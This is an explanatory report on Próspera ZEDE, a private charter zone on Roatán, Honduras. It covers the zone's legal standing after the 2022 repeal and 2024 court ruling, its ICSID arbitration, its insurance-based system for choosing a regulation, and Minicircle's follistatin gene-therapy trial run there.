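# Próspera ZEDE in Honduras as a regulatory haven for biotech and emerging technology

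## The Honduran zone law, its repeal and Próspera's legal standing

Próspera is a privately run zone on Roatán, a Caribbean island off the north coast of Honduras, with a second site at Port Satuyé in the mainland city of La Ceiba. A 2013 law made it possible by letting Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish) write much of their own civil, commercial and industrial law. Honduras Próspera Inc., a US company, promotes and runs the zone. It invites businesses to choose which country's regulation they will follow there, which has attracted gene-therapy and longevity ventures in particular. The Honduran Congress repealed the ZEDE law in 2022, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that it had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera has continued to operate, and the company is pursuing a claim against Honduras before an international tribunal.

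Erick Brimen, a US national, set up the company in Delaware in August 2017 with several partners, including Gabriel Delgado. Some of the money came from Pronomos Capital, a venture fund for new cities whose backers include the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel. The headline of El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) calls Próspera Thiel's private city, which overstates his role because he invested indirectly, through the fund.

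Próspera's size is harder to establish. The best neutral record is the *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), a ruling in the arbitration at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states. In its founding application of December 2017, the company reported rights to acquire 188 acres, with about a kilometre of beachfront, and early talks over another 350 acres nearby. Later counts of residents, registered firms and dollars invested come mostly from the company. The arbitrators have not settled these figures, and in 2025 they still referred to the company's "alleged investments".

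### Two attempts at a zone law

The idea for the zones came from the economist Paul Romer, who proposed that poor countries set aside empty land for "charter cities", new towns with better rules than the surrounding country, perhaps with a foreign government as guarantor. In 2011 the Honduran Congress passed a version of this plan, calling the zones Special Development Regions. Romer fell out with the government over the project and left in 2012. That October the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court struck the scheme down, and in December Congress removed four of the chamber's five judges. The immediate dispute was over a police-reform law, but the same four judges had voted against the zones, and opponents of the zones have always linked the removals to that vote.

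Congress then tried again by amending the constitution. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each of two successive legislative sessions, and the two decrees appeared in January and March 2013. New wording in Articles 294, 303 and 329 gave the ZEDEs a constitutional basis. In September, the ZEDE Organic Law, Decree 120-2013, set out how Honduras would create, govern and supervise them. A lawyer acting on her own behalf challenged the package in January 2014, and in May the Supreme Court, which now included the replacement judges, upheld it.

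Under the amended constitution, a ZEDE had functional and administrative autonomy. National legislation still applied to sovereignty, the application of justice, national defence, foreign relations, elections, and identity papers and passports, and Honduran criminal law remained in force. Most everyday business matters, such as taxes, permits and contract disputes, could follow the zone's own rules. Each zone answered to the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP), a national oversight body, and to a Technical Secretary whom CAMP appointed.

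On paper, Próspera came close to the limits of that division. Its charter provides for tax incentives, a bill of rights and English as an official language beside Spanish. It also provides for police, criminal investigators, an intelligence service, prosecutors and prisons under the zone's exclusive control. Officials answerable to the zone would therefore enforce Honduran criminal law. Ordinary disputes go by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company that Honduras Próspera set up with several US judges and legal scholars. The statutes of the zone's council rank below the charter and set out how a company chooses its regulation.

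Honduras Próspera filed its application on 29 December 2017, and CAMP certified the new zone, then named ZEDE Village of North Bay, the same day. Outsiders therefore had no chance to object between filing and approval, although someone may have reviewed the plan earlier, since the company had been preparing it for months.

### Repeal by statute, then by court

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress passed two decrees that press accounts often treat as one. Decree 33 repealed the Organic Law and took effect when Castro signed it on 26 April. Decree 32 was meant to remove the ZEDEs from the constitution, but as an amendment it needed a second two-thirds vote in the next session, which it never got. Honduras's lawyers told the tribunal that Decree 32 never came into force.

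For more than two years, the constitution provided for zones that no statute regulated. Lawyers for the company call this a legal vacuum. The Supreme Court ended it in a case that the rector of the national university had brought in July 2021. A majority of the Constitutional Chamber found against the zones in February 2024, but the judges were not unanimous, so the case went to the full court. On 20 September 2024 the full court declared the whole framework, both the constitutional articles and the Organic Law, unconstitutional from the beginning (*ex tunc*). The official gazette published the judgment that November.

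The Honduran constitution bars amendments on certain subjects, including the form of government and the national territory, so a court can find an amendment unconstitutional if Congress had no power to make it. The judges also adopted Congress's reasons for Decree 33. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) summarises the grounds from an opponent's perspective, saying that the zones' autonomy reached into essential parts of how the country organises its territory, justice and economy.

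Honduras Próspera, however, argues in its main written pleading, the *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), that the Castro government had stacked the court, that the procedure was irregular and that the decision was contrary to basic principles of Honduran law. It contrasts the decision with the 2014 ruling that upheld the same framework. That comparison helps the company less than it might, because Congress had remade the bench after losing the first time, so the company's opponents can also attribute the 2014 ruling to the choice of judges.

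### Do existing zones keep their rights?

The company's case that its rights outlived the repeal has several layers, and they don't all last equally long.

The Organic Law provided that, if Congress repealed it, it would stay in effect for investors for the term fixed in their legal stability agreements, which could not be shorter than ten years. Honduras Próspera signed such an agreement on 9 March 2021 and amended it on 18 November, ten days before the election that Castro won. The agreement runs until 15 January 2064 or until ten years after the Organic Law's repeal, whichever comes first. Congress repealed the law in April 2022, so by its own wording the agreement protects the company only until April 2032.

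The company's claim to fifty years of legal stability depends on two treaties. CAFTA-DR, the trade agreement between the United States, Central American states and the Dominican Republic, has a most-favoured-nation clause that requires Honduras to treat US investors no less favourably than investors from any other country. A separate treaty between Honduras and Kuwait guarantees Kuwaiti investors fifty years of legal stability. On this argument, the CAFTA-DR clause entitles a US investor in a ZEDE to the same fifty years. The stability agreement also refers to the Kuwaiti clause by name.

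A lawyer for Honduras might argue, with some merit, that this step is not secure. The CAFTA-DR clause covers treatment "in like circumstances", and arbitrators in other cases have disagreed over whether an unused promise in a third country's treaty counts as treatment, or whether an actual investor must have received it.

The company also has an argument under CAFTA-DR that does not rely on Honduras's treaty with Kuwait. CAFTA-DR requires fair and equitable treatment, and Honduras Próspera argues that Honduras, by passing the law, marketing it abroad and signing guarantees, created a legitimate expectation that the company could develop the zone for at least fifty years. The company also claims that if Honduras maintains that the rights no longer exist, it has expropriated them without compensation. This claim has to be conditional because the company's main position is that the rights still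 exist.

Honduras denies that the stability agreement binds the Republic. The Technical Secretary of Próspera ZEDE signed it with Honduras Próspera, so an officer of the zone gave the zone's promoter guarantees in the name of the state. The Organic Law allowed a Technical Secretary to do that. But if the law was void from the beginning (*ex tunc*), then so were the power to sign and the clause that was supposed to survive repeal.

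That reasoning is hard to challenge within Honduras because no higher court can reverse the ruling. It carries less weight in the arbitration, because a state generally cannot use its own law to excuse a treaty breach, and the company lists the 2024 judgment among the breaches it alleges. The company is seeking restitution, with damages only as an alternative, but CAFTA-DR lets a state pay damages instead of restoring property. If the company wins, the tribunal could therefore order Honduras to pay for the loss of the zone's legal status, but it could hardly force Honduras to restore that status.

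### The case at ICSID

The arbitration is ICSID case ARB/23/2. Honduras Próspera and two affiliates (its property developer and the arbitration centre) wrote to the government in June and September 2022, apparently got no answer, and filed the case that December. In early 2024 Honduras tried and failed to disqualify a member of the tribunal. That August it raised a preliminary objection that the companies had never gone to a Honduran court.

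International law usually requires a foreigner to try the local courts first, but the ICSID Convention reverses this rule, and a state that wants to keep it must make it a condition of its consent to arbitration. Honduras pointed to a paragraph in Decree 41-88, its 1988 approval of the Convention, that requires investors to exhaust administrative and judicial remedies. The paragraph appears between the Convention's last article and the signatures. Honduras does not seem to have notified ICSID of it, and there was no sign that Honduras had relied on the paragraph in any of four earlier cases.

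The tribunal was more generous to this paragraph than one might expect. It was inclined to accept that Honduras had validly imposed the condition in 1988, given what ICSID's own secretary-general had been advising Latin American states at the time. The objection failed for a different reason, which the ICSID decision of 26 February 2025 sets out in steps:

- CAFTA-DR requires an investor to hand in, with its claim, a written waiver of any right to start or continue proceedings over the same measures in local courts.
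- Honduras cannot demand that an investor finish its local cases before arbitration and also demand that it give them up.
- The two rules cannot coexist, and CAFTA-DR prevails, both because it is later and because the Honduran constitution ranks treaties above ordinary laws.

None of this addressed whether Honduras had wronged the companies. They argued that it had in their memorial of 15 October 2025. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to split the proceedings, so it will consider the objections to its jurisdiction together with the merits.

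Some press reports put the sum at stake at about $10.8 billion, others at $1.6 billion. The larger figure dates from 2022, when the companies announced a claim of up to $10.775 billion, and El Mostrador still gave $10.7 billion in June 2026. The companies' memorial instead relies on a valuation by Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy, which estimates what the business would have earned had Honduras left the law in place and subtracts what it is worth now. The companies also ask for moral damages and interest. The $1.6 billion figure may come from that valuation, but neither is a reliable figure for the sum now before the tribunal. The result of this method depends heavily on assumptions about how fast the zone would have grown and whether its protection would have ended in 2032 or decades later.

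Castro's government gave notice in February 2024 that Honduras would leave ICSID, and the exit took effect that August. The Próspera case was already under way and continued. Honduras rejoined ICSID in August 2026, but this did not change the zones' legal standing within the country. Cruz (2026) noted a month later in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that the zones "remain legally void".

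### An agreement and a criminal complaint

Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had passed the zone law, became president in January 2026. The state has since dealt with Próspera in two quite different ways.

On 17 July the economic development minister, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's Technical Secretary. According to Pineda, it recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors, and Próspera will promote investment in energy, tourism, real estate, creative industries and data centres. Pineda, an opponent of the zone, takes this to mean that Próspera will represent Honduras in economic matters, but the actual wording may well be more modest. The signing is notable even so, because the Supreme Court has declared the zone void.

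Two months later the state attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, took an opposing position after Próspera swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as its "civil prosecutor". Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, reported that Aspra had at first thought of talks with Próspera to resolve the legal conflict, but that the appointment made him consider other steps. By 21 September his office had filed a criminal complaint with public prosecutors against Hernández Franks and Colindres, who had signed with the minister in July. Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, reported that the alleged offences are treason and usurpation of public functions. Aspra's argument follows from the 2024 ruling: if the framework was void from its origin, no appointment under it is valid.

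Aspra's office also defends Honduras in the arbitration, which may help explain the severity of its complaint. Honduras would have difficulty arguing that the zone has no legal existence while letting it appoint prosecutors. The July agreement creates the same difficulty, and the company's lawyers will probably use it. A complaint is only a request to investigate, however. Próspera replied the next day by proposing a round table with Aspra's office and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Aspra also announced that the arbitrators would visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments.

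Opposition outside the government has also picked up again. *Honduras* (2026), from the left-wing Spanish outlet Tercera Información, described popular movements mobilising against the zones in late October and called the issue one of the most divisive in both the 2021 and 2025 election campaigns.

### Crawfish Rock

The local people with the most at stake live in Crawfish Rock, a small village of English-speaking Black islanders beside the original site. The Organic Law allowed the state to expropriate land for a zone, and villagers feared losing their homes as Próspera expanded. They also quarrelled with the company over the village's water supply, and they complain that nobody properly consulted them before the zone existed.

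Próspera says it buys land only from willing sellers and will not accept expropriated property. This promise did not change what the law permitted. On consultation, Honduras Próspera tells the tribunal that it had the support of neighbouring communities in 2018 and 2019 and has invested in their development. Even if that is true, CAMP had already approved the zone by then. Pineda now makes the same complaint about Satuyé, where he says Próspera will promote projects on the territory of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people of the coast, without consulting them first.

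## How a company in Próspera chooses its regulation

Most businesses in Próspera need only follow a general code of private law and a handful of statutes. Próspera treats some lines of business, such as health, finance and construction, more strictly and calls them regulated industries. A company in one of these also formally chooses the body of regulation it will follow, which is called a regulatory election. An insurer then does much of the checking that a government agency would do elsewhere.

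### Who makes the rules

The zone's highest law is Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws of "Prospera ZEDE"* (2026), which replaced a first charter of August 2018. It creates a council of nine members. Honduras Próspera, the zone's promoter, picks four and residents pick four, except that landowners fill two of the residents' seats until the zone has more than 6,000 residents per square kilometre. CAMP appoints the ninth member, the Technical Secretary. Until August 2025 landowners had one vote for every square metre they owned, and Honduras Próspera presumably had many votes because it supplied the zone's first land. The council can now decide by rule whether and how landowners vote.

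A rule needs six votes, two-thirds of all nine council seats. The promoter's four members can therefore block any rule, but they need two more votes to pass one. The promoter would keep this veto even after the zone fills up. Próspera tells prospective residents that they will then select most of the officials who make its laws. They would choose four council members and nominate the Technical Secretary, but those five members could not pass a rule without a vote from one of the promoter's four.

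Residents do not seem to have a representative on the council at present. Próspera ZEDE lists seven members: Jorge Colindres as Technical Secretary, four people from the promoter (including Erick Brimen and Gabriel Delgado) and two from the property owners. Brimen is also the council's secretary, and the council has a quorum only if the secretary or a stand-in attends. Residents can repeal rules by referendum only once they number more than 10,000. In August 2024 Próspera counted 79 full-time residents.

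The Technical Secretary issues the rules and, on paper, represents the Honduran state, but may act only with the council's prior approval. Within three days of taking office, the Secretary must sign an agreement with the promoter to follow the charter. If the Secretary refuses, a simple majority of the council can remove him or her, unless CAMP objects.

CAMP was supposed to be the outside check, and Próspera still tells the public that CAMP must approve the zone's rules. But under the charter, CAMP's silence counts as approval after 60 days for a statute and 15 for a regulation. According to Próspera ZEDE's index of statutes, CAMP expressly approved the 2019 tax statute and, in under two weeks, a 2020 amendment on private security. The land law, the labour law and the law that makes insurance compulsory all took effect because the deadline passed. CAMP may have read these laws and had no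 objection. Since 2022, however, Honduras has had no statute that gives CAMP its powers, and if the committee no longer has any members, the charter still treats its silence as approval.

### The default law and the regulated industries

Whichever regulation a company chooses, it remains subject to the Roatán Common Law Code, which the zone adopted in December 2018. Honduran private law is based on comprehensive codes, whereas common law develops through court decisions. The Roatán code adopts the US "restatements", which are scholars' summaries of those decisions, along with model US business codes. Its central duty is to take reasonable care, and what that means depends on the case. In a policy on building work, Próspera ZEDE (2025) quotes the restatements' rule that following local custom is evidence that a builder took reasonable care, but is not conclusive.

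*Regulated Industries*, a help page by Daniel Frazee for Próspera's customers, lists ten regulated industries: agriculture, construction, food, finance and insurance, health, energy, manufacturing, mining, waste management and private security. Manufacturing includes making drugs and medical devices. A company outside the ten, such as a language school, does not have to make a regulatory election. It is subject to the common law code and to general statutes on matters such as labour, hazardous materials and coral reefs.

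Within a regulated industry, the extra duties apply to people and firms that use professional judgement, not staff who carry out their instructions. Anyone unsure of their status can ask the council. Próspera suspends the stricter liability while the question is pending, provided the person asked in good faith and before anyone was hurt.

### The regulatory election

A company in one of the ten industries can do any of the following:

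- It can follow the rules of Honduras or of a Best Practice Peer Country, meaning a country on Próspera's list, as if it were located there.
- It can propose its own framework, which Próspera calls an "optimal regulation", or adopt one that the council has already approved for somebody else.
- It can make no election. It then answers only to common law, but an injured person can claim three times their actual losses plus legal fees, and can pursue owners and officers personally.

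A company that picks a peer country must also pick a place within it. A clinic that elects Houston, for example, must follow the federal, Texas, county and city rules for clinics. Frazee, in *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries*, recommends this route mainly to companies that already operate lawfully in the place they elect. Other companies can try to emulate that place's rules. For them the system is quite loose, and the legal test is good faith. Houston inspectors will not visit Roatán, so Frazee suggests hiring a retired one to swear that the premises would have passed inspection. Frazee also advises companies to define their business narrowly, so that a clinic offering only X-rays calls itself a radiology lab and avoids the rules for hospitals.

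A company that wants its own framework petitions the council and has to show that the proposal protects people's legal rights at least as well as the other options. The proposal can combine rules from several countries. Próspera points out that CAMP has only 15 days to object to the resulting framework, compared with 60 for a new statute. A company that files a complete draft in good faith can operate under it while the council considers it, before anyone else has approved the rules.

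Companies must state their election in their contracts. One that hides it risks a penalty of three times any damage it causes.

### The health rules

According to Frazee's *Health Industry Regulation*, clinics, laboratories and individual practitioners may use any drug, device, procedure or biological agent that regulators in Honduras or any peer country have approved, in the manner approved. One approval is enough, so the most permissive regulator sets the standard. The number of peer countries therefore matters, but Próspera's lists differ. Frazee's *Best Practice Peer Countries* names 30 as of August 2023, while the health page has 34, adding Colombia, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Próspera's general FAQ mentions both 35 and 36.

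Recognition does not cover a treatment that no country has approved. For such treatments, the zone has two frameworks of its own, the Próspera Health Services Regulation A and the Próspera Medical Innovation and Safety Regulation. Próspera describes the first as heavily influenced by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) standards. Clinical trials generally count as health care, so the people who run them need a regulatory election and insurance, as clinics do.

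Practitioners must obtain a patient's informed consent and tell the patient which regulation they have elected and what licences they hold. Outside an emergency, a practitioner who fails to do this is presumptively liable for battery, the common-law wrong of touching someone without permission. Only practitioners who have elected a peer country's rules or an optimal regulation may call themselves doctors or surgeons, so a patient can infer from either title that some written set of medical rules applies.

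Frazee's page is a customer summary more than two years old. The binding texts are the two regulations and the Industrial Regulation Statute of June 2019. The council amended that statute at least five times in its first thirteen months, and Próspera ZEDE has also published guidance from the Technical Secretary's office on health law, ethics and reasonable care, so some details on the page may be out of date.

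### Regulatory insurance

Every full-time resident must hold liability cover, and people and firms in regulated industries generally need more of it. Frazee, in *Regulatory Insurance Explained*, gives these figures:

| Who needs it | Minimum cover | Highest annual premium from the insurer of last resort |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time residents, including companies | $20,000 | $260 |
| Larger farming, building and food businesses | $60,000 | $780 |
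| Health | $500,000 | $7,080 |
| Energy and manufacturing | $500,000 | $14,160 |
| Finance and insurance | $500,000 or 7% of funds handled in a year, whichever is less | $390,000 or 1% of projected funds, whichever is less |
| Mining and waste management | $3 million | $390,000 |

Private security firms negotiate their terms. The minimums are softer than they look, because the insurer of last resort can agree to lower ones.

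That insurer is Próspera Insurance Company. It is an affiliate of the General Service Provider, the private company that runs many of the zone's services under contract. Other firms may compete with it as "Qualified Insurers". A Qualified Insurer must pay another insurer to cover half of its policy liabilities, and must keep 12% of the premiums it receives in a reserve account. Frazee does not make clear whether the same ratios apply to the insurer of last resort.

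A new client of the insurer of last resort starts under an interim endorsement, an addition to the policy that lets the client open quickly but gives the insurer wide discretion to inspect or suspend the client's work. Over three to six months, an auditor studies the business and recommends permanent conditions. After that, an expert the client chooses certifies its compliance, typically every quarter. The insurer's auditor checks those certificates, typically twice a year, at the client's expense. An expert who certifies fraudulently is personally liable for three times the resulting damage. If the insurer ends the policy, the client has to stop operating unless it can find another insurer.

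### Arbitration and taxes

Anyone who enters Próspera signs an Agreement of Coexistence with the zone, which commits them to resolving disputes at the Próspera Arbitration Center unless the parties agree on another forum. Próspera ZEDE's *Arbitration Statute 2019* (2019) makes arbitration mandatory for certain disputes. Próspera says the centre must decide every case within a year and decides many within 60 days.

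A patient might prefer a forum that the promoter did not create, such as the American Arbitration Association. But the standard insurance policy pays only for losses from proceedings at the Próspera centre, so a patient who goes elsewhere gives up the insurance money.

A patient who wins in arbitration must also collect the award. The charter assigns enforcement to a special Próspera court and, if that court is missing or fails to act, relies on courts in foreign countries that have signed the New York Convention on arbitration awards. A winner may well need those foreign courts now, and they help only if the loser has property abroad. Próspera warned its customers in its *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2025) that the repeal and the court ruling put contracts and the zone's regulatory authority at risk, among other things.

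Próspera's taxes are low, with an advertised 10% income tax, 1% tax on land value and 5% value-added tax on retail sales. Erick Brimen's *Honduras Próspera* gives effective income tax rates of 5% for individuals and 1% for companies. These rates are consistent with the charter, which lets the zone presume that up to half of a person's revenue, and up to a tenth of a company's, is taxable income. A company taxed on a tenth of its revenue would pay 1% of that revenue, which is a fifth of its profit if its profit margin is 5%. The zone has since adopted a "tax harmonization" statute and a lump-sum regime, which may have changed the details.

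### A hypothetical clinic

If a clinic wants to sell an injection that no country has approved and elects Houston's regulation, US drug law will also apply, and the clinic could at most give the injection in a clinical trial that meets American standards. It will more likely use one of Próspera's two health regulations, or petition for its own framework and start operating under the draft. It could also elect no regulation, but then its physician could not use the title of doctor.

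The clinic applies to the insurer of last resort with its staff's CVs, its consent forms and the name of the expert who will certify its compliance. If the insurer accepts, the clinic pays at most $7,080 a year for $500,000 of annual cover. The physician also needs a policy, which the sums below exclude.

A patient signs the consent form, has the injection and suffers liver damage that costs her $400,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The form does not bar her claim, but she must show that the clinic broke a legal duty, for instance by skipping a blood test that a careful physician would have ordered. If she wins and the clinic followed its elected rules in good faith, she gets $400,000, paid by the policy less any deductible.

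If the clinic had made no election, the award would be $1.2 million plus her legal fees. The policy pays $500,000, which leaves $700,000 for her to seek from the clinic and then from its owners. Each owner is liable for no more than the larger of their investment and their last year's salary. If the clinic has no money and its only owner had invested $300,000 and drawn $120,000 in salary, she can collect another $300,000, bringing her total to $800,000, which is still twice her loss.

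If a contaminated batch injured five patients to the same degree, their losses would total $2 million, but the annual limit would leave only $100,000 for each of them. If the clinic had followed the rules it elected, the patients could not ordinarily recover the rest from its owners. If the harm were a tumour that appeared ten years later, the policy would pay only if it were still in force, because it covers claims that patients bring during its term.

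### Can an insurer do a regulator's work?

Próspera sells itself mostly on speed and cost. Its paper *The World's Most Flexible Jurisdiction for Health & Biotech* puts the regulatory cost of bringing a product to market at about $300,000, compared with $300 million under the FDA, and envisions several insurers competing to supervise companies.

The argument for supervision by insurers is that officials lose nothing by delaying a good drug, while an insurer earns nothing from a client it turns away and pays for injuries caused by a client it supervises badly, so it has a reason to avoid both mistakes. The argument for reciprocity is that if Japanese regulators have already examined a device, examining it again on Roatán adds expense and probably not much safety.

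The cost comparison is weaker because much of the money companies spend on FDA approval pays for trials that show whether a drug works, and $300,000 in Próspera does not buy the same evidence. Insurers have little reason to ask for that evidence, because a useless but harmless injection would produce few claims.

Even for injuries, the incentive depends on the insurer being able to charge more for greater risk, and the insurer of last resort can't charge a clinic more than $7,080. Qualified Insurers have no such cap, but if one of them charged $60,000 to cover an untested gene therapy, the clinic would take the capped policy if it could get it. The insurer of last resort therefore has to limit risk mostly by refusing coverage, where an ordinary insurer would raise the price, and for a new treatment it has hardly any record of past injuries on which to base a refusal. The capped premium is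 also small relative to the risk. With half the liability reinsured, one full loss at a clinic would cost the insurer $250,000, about what 35 clinics pay in a year. The 12% reserve on those premiums would hold about $30,000.

The insurer of last resort is not independent of the people who gain when more clinics open. Its affiliate, the General Service Provider, receives a share of the zone's tax revenue. Honduras Próspera set up the arbitration centre that hears the claims, and picks four of the nine council members who vote on new frameworks. Under the charter, owning shares in the promoter does not by itself give those four a conflict of interest, as long as their ownership is public. But the company also has an incentive to prevent harm, since a patient's death would hurt the whole zone's reputation. That incentive is probably weakest for harms that take years to appear.

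Borrowed rules are hardest to enforce when they depend on the judgement of a regulator that does not operate in the zone. A retired Houston inspector can tell whether a fire door meets the code, but nobody on Roatán can replace the FDA reviewers who would decide whether a trial was safe enough to begin. Frazee accepts a similar point about finance, where companies that deal with foreign banks may need an "incontestably public" regulator. The zone therefore has one, the Roatán Financial Services Authority, but it has no specialised equivalent for health.

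Little evidence shows how the system performs in practice. Frazee explains that an insurer can reject an applicant for excessive risk, weak qualifications or a likely breach of Honduran criminal law. An applicant rejected by the insurer of last resort can challenge the decision in arbitration, where the loser pays the costs. But Frazee gives no count of rejections, cancelled policies or claims paid. Próspera ZEDE's notices record one clear act of enforcement, in which the public financial regulator, rather than an insurer, ordered the forced liquidation of a firm called Seshat Bank.

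## Gene therapy and longevity ventures in Próspera

Minicircle, a start-up from Austin, Texas, has made the most visible use of Próspera's health rules. It sells a DNA injection that it promotes for building muscle and lengthening life, and it treated its first trial participants on Roatán in August 2022. The founders, Mac Davis, Walter Patterson and Tristan Roberts, came out of biohacking, in which people try unapproved treatments on themselves. In 2017 Roberts injected himself on Facebook Live with a gene therapy against HIV. The amount of virus in his body then rose, according to The New Republic's *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death*.

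### Follistatin, with and without a virus

Myostatin is a protein that limits muscle growth. Follistatin, which nearly every tissue produces, binds to myostatin and keeps it from reaching its receptor on muscle cells. Mice born without myostatin have about twice the normal muscle mass, and mice that overproduce follistatin gain even more. This suggests that follistatin also blocks other proteins that restrain growth, according to *Follistatin Gene Therapy Improves Ambulation in Becker Muscular Dystrophy*, a paper by the researchers who first tried the gene in people. Follistatin also binds activin, which stimulates a fertility hormone, so the researchers chose FS344, a version of the gene whose protein binds activin about ten times more weakly than the other main form does. Minicircle uses the same version.

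*A phase 1/2a follistatin gene therapy trial for becker muscular dystrophy* (Mendell, Sahenk and colleagues, 2015) tested the follistatin gene in six people with an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The researchers injected it into the patients' thigh muscles using an adeno-associated virus, a small virus that can carry a new gene into cells, and measured how far the patients could walk in six minutes. Four patients walked 29, 58, 108 and 125 metres farther and two did not improve, according to the abstract in Institut de Myologie's *Safety of follistatin gene therapy in patients with Becker muscular dystrophy*. The trial had no untreated group, and every patient also took a steroid for some weeks, so the gene may not explain the whole gain.

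A second trial, reported in Mendell, Sahenk and Al-Zaidy (2017), *Follistatin gene therapy for sporadic inclusion body myositis improves functional outcomes*, did compare six treated people with eight similar untreated patients. All had a muscle disease that usually begins after 50. The treated patients' walking distance improved by 56 metres a year, while the untreated patients' fell by about 26. The treated patients also followed an exercise programme, which could account for some of the difference. A third trial, in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, enrolled three of a planned six participants. SCGE's database entry, *Clinical Intramuscular Gene Transfer of rAAV1.CMV.huFollistatin344 Trial*, now lists the treatment's development as inactive.

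Minicircle's product might not work even if the virus does. It carries the gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, instead of in a virus. The DNA normally stays separate from the patient's chromosomes, so the effect should fade. People can probably take repeat doses, because there is no viral shell for the immune system to learn to attack. But fewer cells take up the gene. In MIT Technology Review, the gene-therapy production expert Robert Kotin called the technology controversial and said it had given contradictory results. David Ishee, a biohacker who designed an earlier version, compared using it to digging a swimming pool with a shovel when others have a backhoe. The virus trials also enrolled people with wasted muscles, whereas Minicircle's customers are mostly healthy.

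### Minicircle's first trial

The first six participants included an investor in the company and several friends of the company. They combined the injection with a holiday, and Patterson called the trip "experimental medical tourism" (News2Share, 2023). Minicircle then planned to treat 50 people in this first phase, 250 in a second, and 1,500 by the end of a third.

The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov lists the first phase as NCT06411366, with 43 participants. MedPath's *Phase I*, a copy of the entry, says everyone received the plasmid, with no placebo or untreated group for comparison. The clinic took blood just before the injection and three months after it to measure follistatin. It also planned body scans for muscle and fat, and tests of "epigenetic age", an estimate of a person's age from chemical marks on their DNA. Staff watched participants briefly after the injection, and participants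 could later report side effects through an online form.

The trial ran from 18 August 2022 to 31 August 2023, according to AI Analytics' *Phase I*, another copy of the registry entry. Minicircle seems to have registered the trial only after it ended. The entry was last updated on 13 May 2024, and the registry was issuing numbers in the same range at about that time. A sponsor that registers late can leave out measurements that went badly, because it hasn't committed to them in advance, though there is no evidence that Minicircle did this.

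Minicircle began to publicise results well before that. *Bryan Johnson is being used as a human guinea pig* (Royle, 2023) reported its claim that participants had taken about 11 years off their "genetic age". The company later issued its own report of favourable results at three months, but as of 2025 no peer-reviewed journal had published the data.

Minicircle began selling its gene therapy before the trial was published. Bryan Johnson, a technology entrepreneur known for trying to reverse his own ageing, had the injection on 10 September 2023, ten days after the trial's official end. Minicircle treated him for free for the publicity, while other customers pay $25,000 or more. Davis told The New Republic that the trial participants had not paid.

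### The clinic and its ethics board

The Global Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (GARM), a stem-cell clinic on Roatán, gave the injections. It is unclear whether GARM was inside Próspera at the time. The registry gives its location only as Roatán, and The New Republic describes it as near the zone in one passage and inside it in another. During the first participants' visit, GARM held a wellness week at Pristine Bay, a resort that had recently become part of Próspera. The treatment probably came under the zone's rules, but the location of one event isn't enough to confirm that.

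The registry and press accounts don't identify the regulatory election that covered the trial. The zone's consent rules required practitioners to disclose the election to each patient, but outsiders can't check whether the trial followed the applicable rules.

GARM's in-house ethics board approved the study. Roberts, who has since left Minicircle, said that approval there took only weeks. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of California, Irvine, objects that such a board might simply approve whatever the clinic and the company already planned. Davis replies that the process resembled an American one. The paperwork may have been similar, but GARM now sells the injection it approved for testing, so it had a financial interest in the trial going well.

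### What 43 people can show

A trial like this can detect common side effects that appear within weeks, but it is much less able to detect rare ones. Even if none of the 43 participants had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 7%, because at that rate a group of this size would have no serious reactions about one time in twenty.

It can also show, within limits, whether follistatin in the blood rose. Johnson reported a 160% rise. Ishee, who took a follistatin gene therapy himself and posted his results, argued that they were too noisy to interpret and that follistatin levels may fluctuate naturally. A modest average rise would be hard to interpret with only one reading before treatment, one after, and no untreated people for comparison.

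The effect on muscle is even harder to establish, because people who expect an injection to make them stronger may train more and eat better, and a body scan can't distinguish the results from the effect of a gene. Johnson had set almost no new records in the gym by December 2023. Three months is too short to observe any effect on lifespan, and a lower epigenetic age is not the same as a longer life.

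Christin Glorioso, a physician and neuroscientist, wrote that follistatin and similar unregulated gene therapies "likely will kill someone" through cancer or liver failure. She may be wrong about the likelihood, but three months of follow-up could hardly rule out a slow-growing cancer. The trial's registry entry doesn't list a history of cancer as a reason to exclude participants, although the entries for Minicircle's later trials do. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had at first written favourably about Próspera, concluded in 2025 that Minicircle was "either confused or fraudulent".

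Minicircle's supporters mostly defend the attempt to run a trial. Fight Aging!'s *A Shabby Pop-Sci Article on the Minicircle Trial of Follistatin Gene Therapy*, a blog post by a trial participant, calls the study responsible and cheap and its volunteers educated and aware of what they were doing. The participant had signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not share his results until Minicircle published. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who was not familiar with Minicircle's work specifically, welcomed the move from self-experiments to full trials and thought it could cut costs dramatically "as long as nothing goes wrong". Davis accepts that the study could have been better and says he is proud that the company finished it at all, which is a reasonable defense of a pilot study but not much support for a $25,000 product.

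### The klotho trials

Minicircle registered two small trials involving klotho, a protein that declines with age, instead of the larger follistatin trials. Mice that make extra klotho live up to 30% longer, and klotho injections improved memory in older monkeys. But too much klotho may be harmful. A child whose genetic disorder raised her klotho levels had weak bones and growth problems.

| | Klotho alone | Klotho with follistatin |
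|---|---|---|
| Registry number | NCT07216781 | NCT07285629 |
| Planned participants | 24 | 30 |
| Ages | 23 to 90 | 50 to 80 |
| Start | 6 October 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Planned completion | August 2026 | June 2026 |

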